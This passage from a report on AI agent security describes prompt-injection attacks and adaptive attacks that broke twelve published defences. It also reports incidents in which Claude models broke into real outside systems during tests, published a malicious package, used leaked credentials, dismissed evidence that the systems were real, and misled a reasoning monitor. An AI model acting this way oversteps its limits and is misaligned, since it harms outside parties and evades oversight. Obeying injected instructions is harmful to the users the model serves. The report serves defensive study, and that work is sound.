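In one attack found this way, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Like Trident's planners in the section on network defence, the attacker can plan long operations, some of which take the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI reports that the attacker also found strategies that its human testers had not. It has not said how often the attacks succeeded before and after retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much the process helped.

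As in Go, the attacker can practise against the actual target. OpenAI's attacker also sees the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The important modelling assumptions are about which attacks the attacker will try and what counts as success.

Shi and colleagues describe these choices for Gemini. For each test scenario, they fixed the kind of secret to steal (a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token) and the tool that could leak it (email or calendar). They then created 2,000 conversations with fictional users, each containing a different invented secret. A real attacker wouldn't know what a user had said earlier, so a single injection had to work across many conversations. An injection succeeded only if Gemini called the right function with the right secret, so one that made Gemini give the user a false summary would have counted as a failure.

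Gemini 2.0 had little resistance to prompt injection without added defences. In every scenario, at least one of three automated methods found an injection that worked in more than 70% of the test conversations. Creating a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

### Retraining Gemini

To train Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues created thousands of new attacks in different styles and situations, based on ones that had succeeded. To get examples of good behaviour, they added a warning about private information to the prompt and kept only the responses in which Gemini ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. The training data included attacks through email but none through the calendar.

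The researchers then developed new attacks against the retrained model. The table shows how often the best injection from each method stole a passport number.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of attacks | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor–critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

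The average fell from 89% to 42%, and Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and tree of attacks, which has a language model rewrite the injection in ordinary language, still succeeded almost every time through the calendar. It found its best calendar injection after 2,160 queries to the retrained model, Gemini 2.5, half as many as it had needed for Gemini 2.0.

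Beam search, which adds random fragments of text, seems to have stopped working. But the 0% success rate may overstate Gemini's resistance. Shi and colleagues warn that a defence can deprive a search of useful feedback without removing the underlying weakness.

Shi and colleagues had also tested Gemini 2.5 with a large set of injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only this test.

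Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no special training, so the warning probably accounts for most of the improvement. But it may also stop the agent from sharing private information when the user wants it to, such as giving a passport number to an airline.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

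*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks developed against each defended system. Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful answers from a model. The attacks came from several automated methods and from a competition with more than 500 human participants.

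The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, including 2% for MetaSecAlign on a standard set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran the same set against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and measured rates as low as 1%. The table shows the results when the automated attackers could adapt.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
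| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | All cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Each uses a separate model to detect attacks | Over 90% for each |
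| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | All cases tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

In a selected set of tests, the human participants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The humans had an advantage, because hundreds of people with different ideas were competing against one search method.

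Nasr and colleagues favoured the attackers by giving them plenty of computing power and giving the search method access to each detector's confidence score that a text was malicious. The researchers tested whether the defences could fail, and did not measure how much effort a criminal would need. The rates come from different tests, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove that it is the strongest of the 12 defences.

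### What a fixed list of attacks can measure

A developer who tests an agent on a fixed list of attacks learns how well it performs against a few attackers who can no longer adapt. If the agent has trained on similar attacks, it can perform far better in this test than it would in the worst case, as the hardened Go programs did.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may just repeat the same attack. KataGo's adversaries were similarly repetitive. Developers should therefore count the different weaknesses a collection covers, not just the successful attacks it contains.

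Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation should try as hard as possible to break a defence. A failed attempt doesn't prove the defence secure. They point to earlier work on image recognition, where adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model during training, and only against the kinds of attack included. OpenAI's process is closer to generating new attacks in this way than training on a stored collection of attacks is.

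Attacks developed against an undefended model are still worth running after defences are added. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 with three attack methods, comparing injections developed against the undefended model with adaptive ones developed against the defended system. The adaptive injections did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations, but the non-adaptive ones did better in the other eight. A developer should run both and report the higher success rate. Rerunning a fixed list of attacks is also an easy way to check that an update has not reopened an old weakness.

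### Success rates by number of attempts

Some developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The results in Claude Opus 4.6's card, from February 2026, varied widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

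If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would already be

1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ = 79%.

It took 200 attempts to reach about the same figure, so the attempts can't have been independent. Probably some test cases were easy to break and others were never broken in any attempt. The average attack success rate for single attempts hides this difference, and an attacker who can choose the target or task will look for the easy cases.

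The relevant success rate depends on the attacker. For someone with one valuable target and many chances, it is the rate after 200 attempts. A fraudster who sends the same email to 100,000 agents can hijack 100 of them with a success rate of only 0.1% per email.

Newer models do much better in their developers' tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, lists resistance to prompt injection as the area of agent safety that improved most. The Decoder reports that attacks failed in all 129 of the card's browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

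This is strong evidence of progress, but it doesn't show the problem is solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The scenarios aren't a random sample, because attackers will look for something the test left out. Fifteen attempts is also few for an automated attacker, and the Opus 4.6 results show why it would help to know the rate after 200.

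### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Some defences would work even against an injection nobody has seen before, because they don't depend on recognising it. The simplest is to give the agent fewer permissions. An agent that can read email but not send it can't forward tax documents, however persuasive the injection is. The drawback is that the user has to send every email personally.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a more flexible version called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One language model writes a short program to carry out the user's request. It sees only that request, so malicious text in an email can't add a step to the program. A second model extracts information from the untrusted text but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules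 before taking any action.

If a user asks the agent to find a meeting date in an email and add it to the calendar, the program needs to read one email, extract a date and create one event. An injection in the email could supply the wrong date, but it could not make the agent forward the user's tax documents. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke separates planning from untrusted text in this way.

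The drawback is greatest when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. A request such as "deal with whatever my manager's emails ask for" is hard to plan because the necessary steps are in the emails. Letting emails add steps weakens the protection, but without those steps the agent can't do the job. Someone also has to write the security rules, and a rule that allows too much leaves a gap that no amount of training against injections will reveal.

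OpenAI relies partly on limits that users apply themselves. Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent can't use the person's accounts, and Fortune describes a "Watch Mode" that helps users monitor the agent on sensitive sites. The agent is also supposed to ask for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. OpenAI advises users to check these requests carefully and to give specific instructions, because broad ones make it easier for malicious text to influence the agent. Each measure makes the agent less convenient, and confirmation gives little protection to users who approve every request without reading it.

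These limits are useful even if developers keep improving the models. According to Tech Digest, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in December 2025 to focus on reducing the impact of prompt injection because it may never be entirely preventable.

### Patching after release

OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams against people, so it continues to work on defences after release. When its automated attacker finds a new type of injection, OpenAI retrains the agent, then uses records of the attack to improve monitoring and other safeguards. If outsiders use a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it in the simulator and train against that too. In December 2025, it sent all Atlas users a retrained agent after its automated attacker had found a new class of injections.

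The agent keeps changing, unlike the frozen Go programs, so an injection that took weeks to develop may stop working after an update. Real attacks also correct the simulator's assumptions about what attackers do, which Shi and colleagues' fictional conversations can't do by themselves.

But a patch comes too late for anyone whose documents an attacker already has. If an attack works on 1,000 users' agents a day, and the developer takes five days to notice it and two more to retrain the model and release a fix, the attack affects 7,000 users. Halving the retraining and release time would spare 1,000 users, while noticing the attack after one day would spare 4,000. Monitoring can therefore matter more than fast retraining, especially for an injection with no obvious effect, such as one that adds a false sentence to a summary.

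An updated agent also needs fresh testing, because it may resist the latest injections but remain vulnerable to a variation, as Gemini 2.5 did. OpenAI's attacker can look for such variations before outsiders do, and its access to the agent's reasoning gives it an advantage. The size of that advantage in practice is unknown, because OpenAI has not published results from independent testers' attacks on successive versions.

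### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

Simulated training can also cause trouble when a model treats a real system as another simulation. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. It later found a fourth case. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find hidden information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the company that built the exercises had left a connection open by mistake.

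The table summarises Anthropic's assessment of September 2026.

| Model | What it did | How it described its target | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software store, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its assigned target shut down | Another contestant's target on a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company's name |
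| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered user records at a company with almost the same name as the fictional target | A real company, probably taking part in the exercise | The system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside system and read a person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its token allowance |

The Opus 4.6 version had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, separately because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

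Anthropic first explained that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now considers that explanation too generous. Mythos 5 received plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet but discounted nearly all of it. When researchers showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. The model had identified only 1% that way in its written reasoning during the incident. For example, it described the security companies' scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

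To test whether better evidence would have changed the model's behaviour, the researchers edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there. When they added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of trials, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the live internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of trials it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

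Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but wrongly treated the attack as authorised. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, while a notice forbidding access cut the share of trials in which the model continued from about 69% to 23%. A direct instruction from the operator cut that share to zero.

The models also became harder to stop once they had started on a plan. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of trials if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic describes the underlying problems as biased reasoning that favours whatever lets the model continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

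Anthropic has not found a single cause, but it suspects that simulated training contributed. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so the model may tend to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Mythos 5 used this assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a "sandbox anyway". The card was in fact fictional. If Anthropic is right, the model had learned from a simulator artefact, namely that harmful actions had no real victims in much of its training. However, such behaviour became less common as training went on, which is evidence that training did not consistently reward it.

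One remedy is to train models on tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately, and reward them only for accepting failure. Anthropic had early versions of such tasks but left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning (on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better), while a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8.

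Biased reasoning can also mislead monitoring programs. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the model has acted, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incidents to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The test therefore can't measure how often they would do the same on a real system they had mistaken for a simulation.
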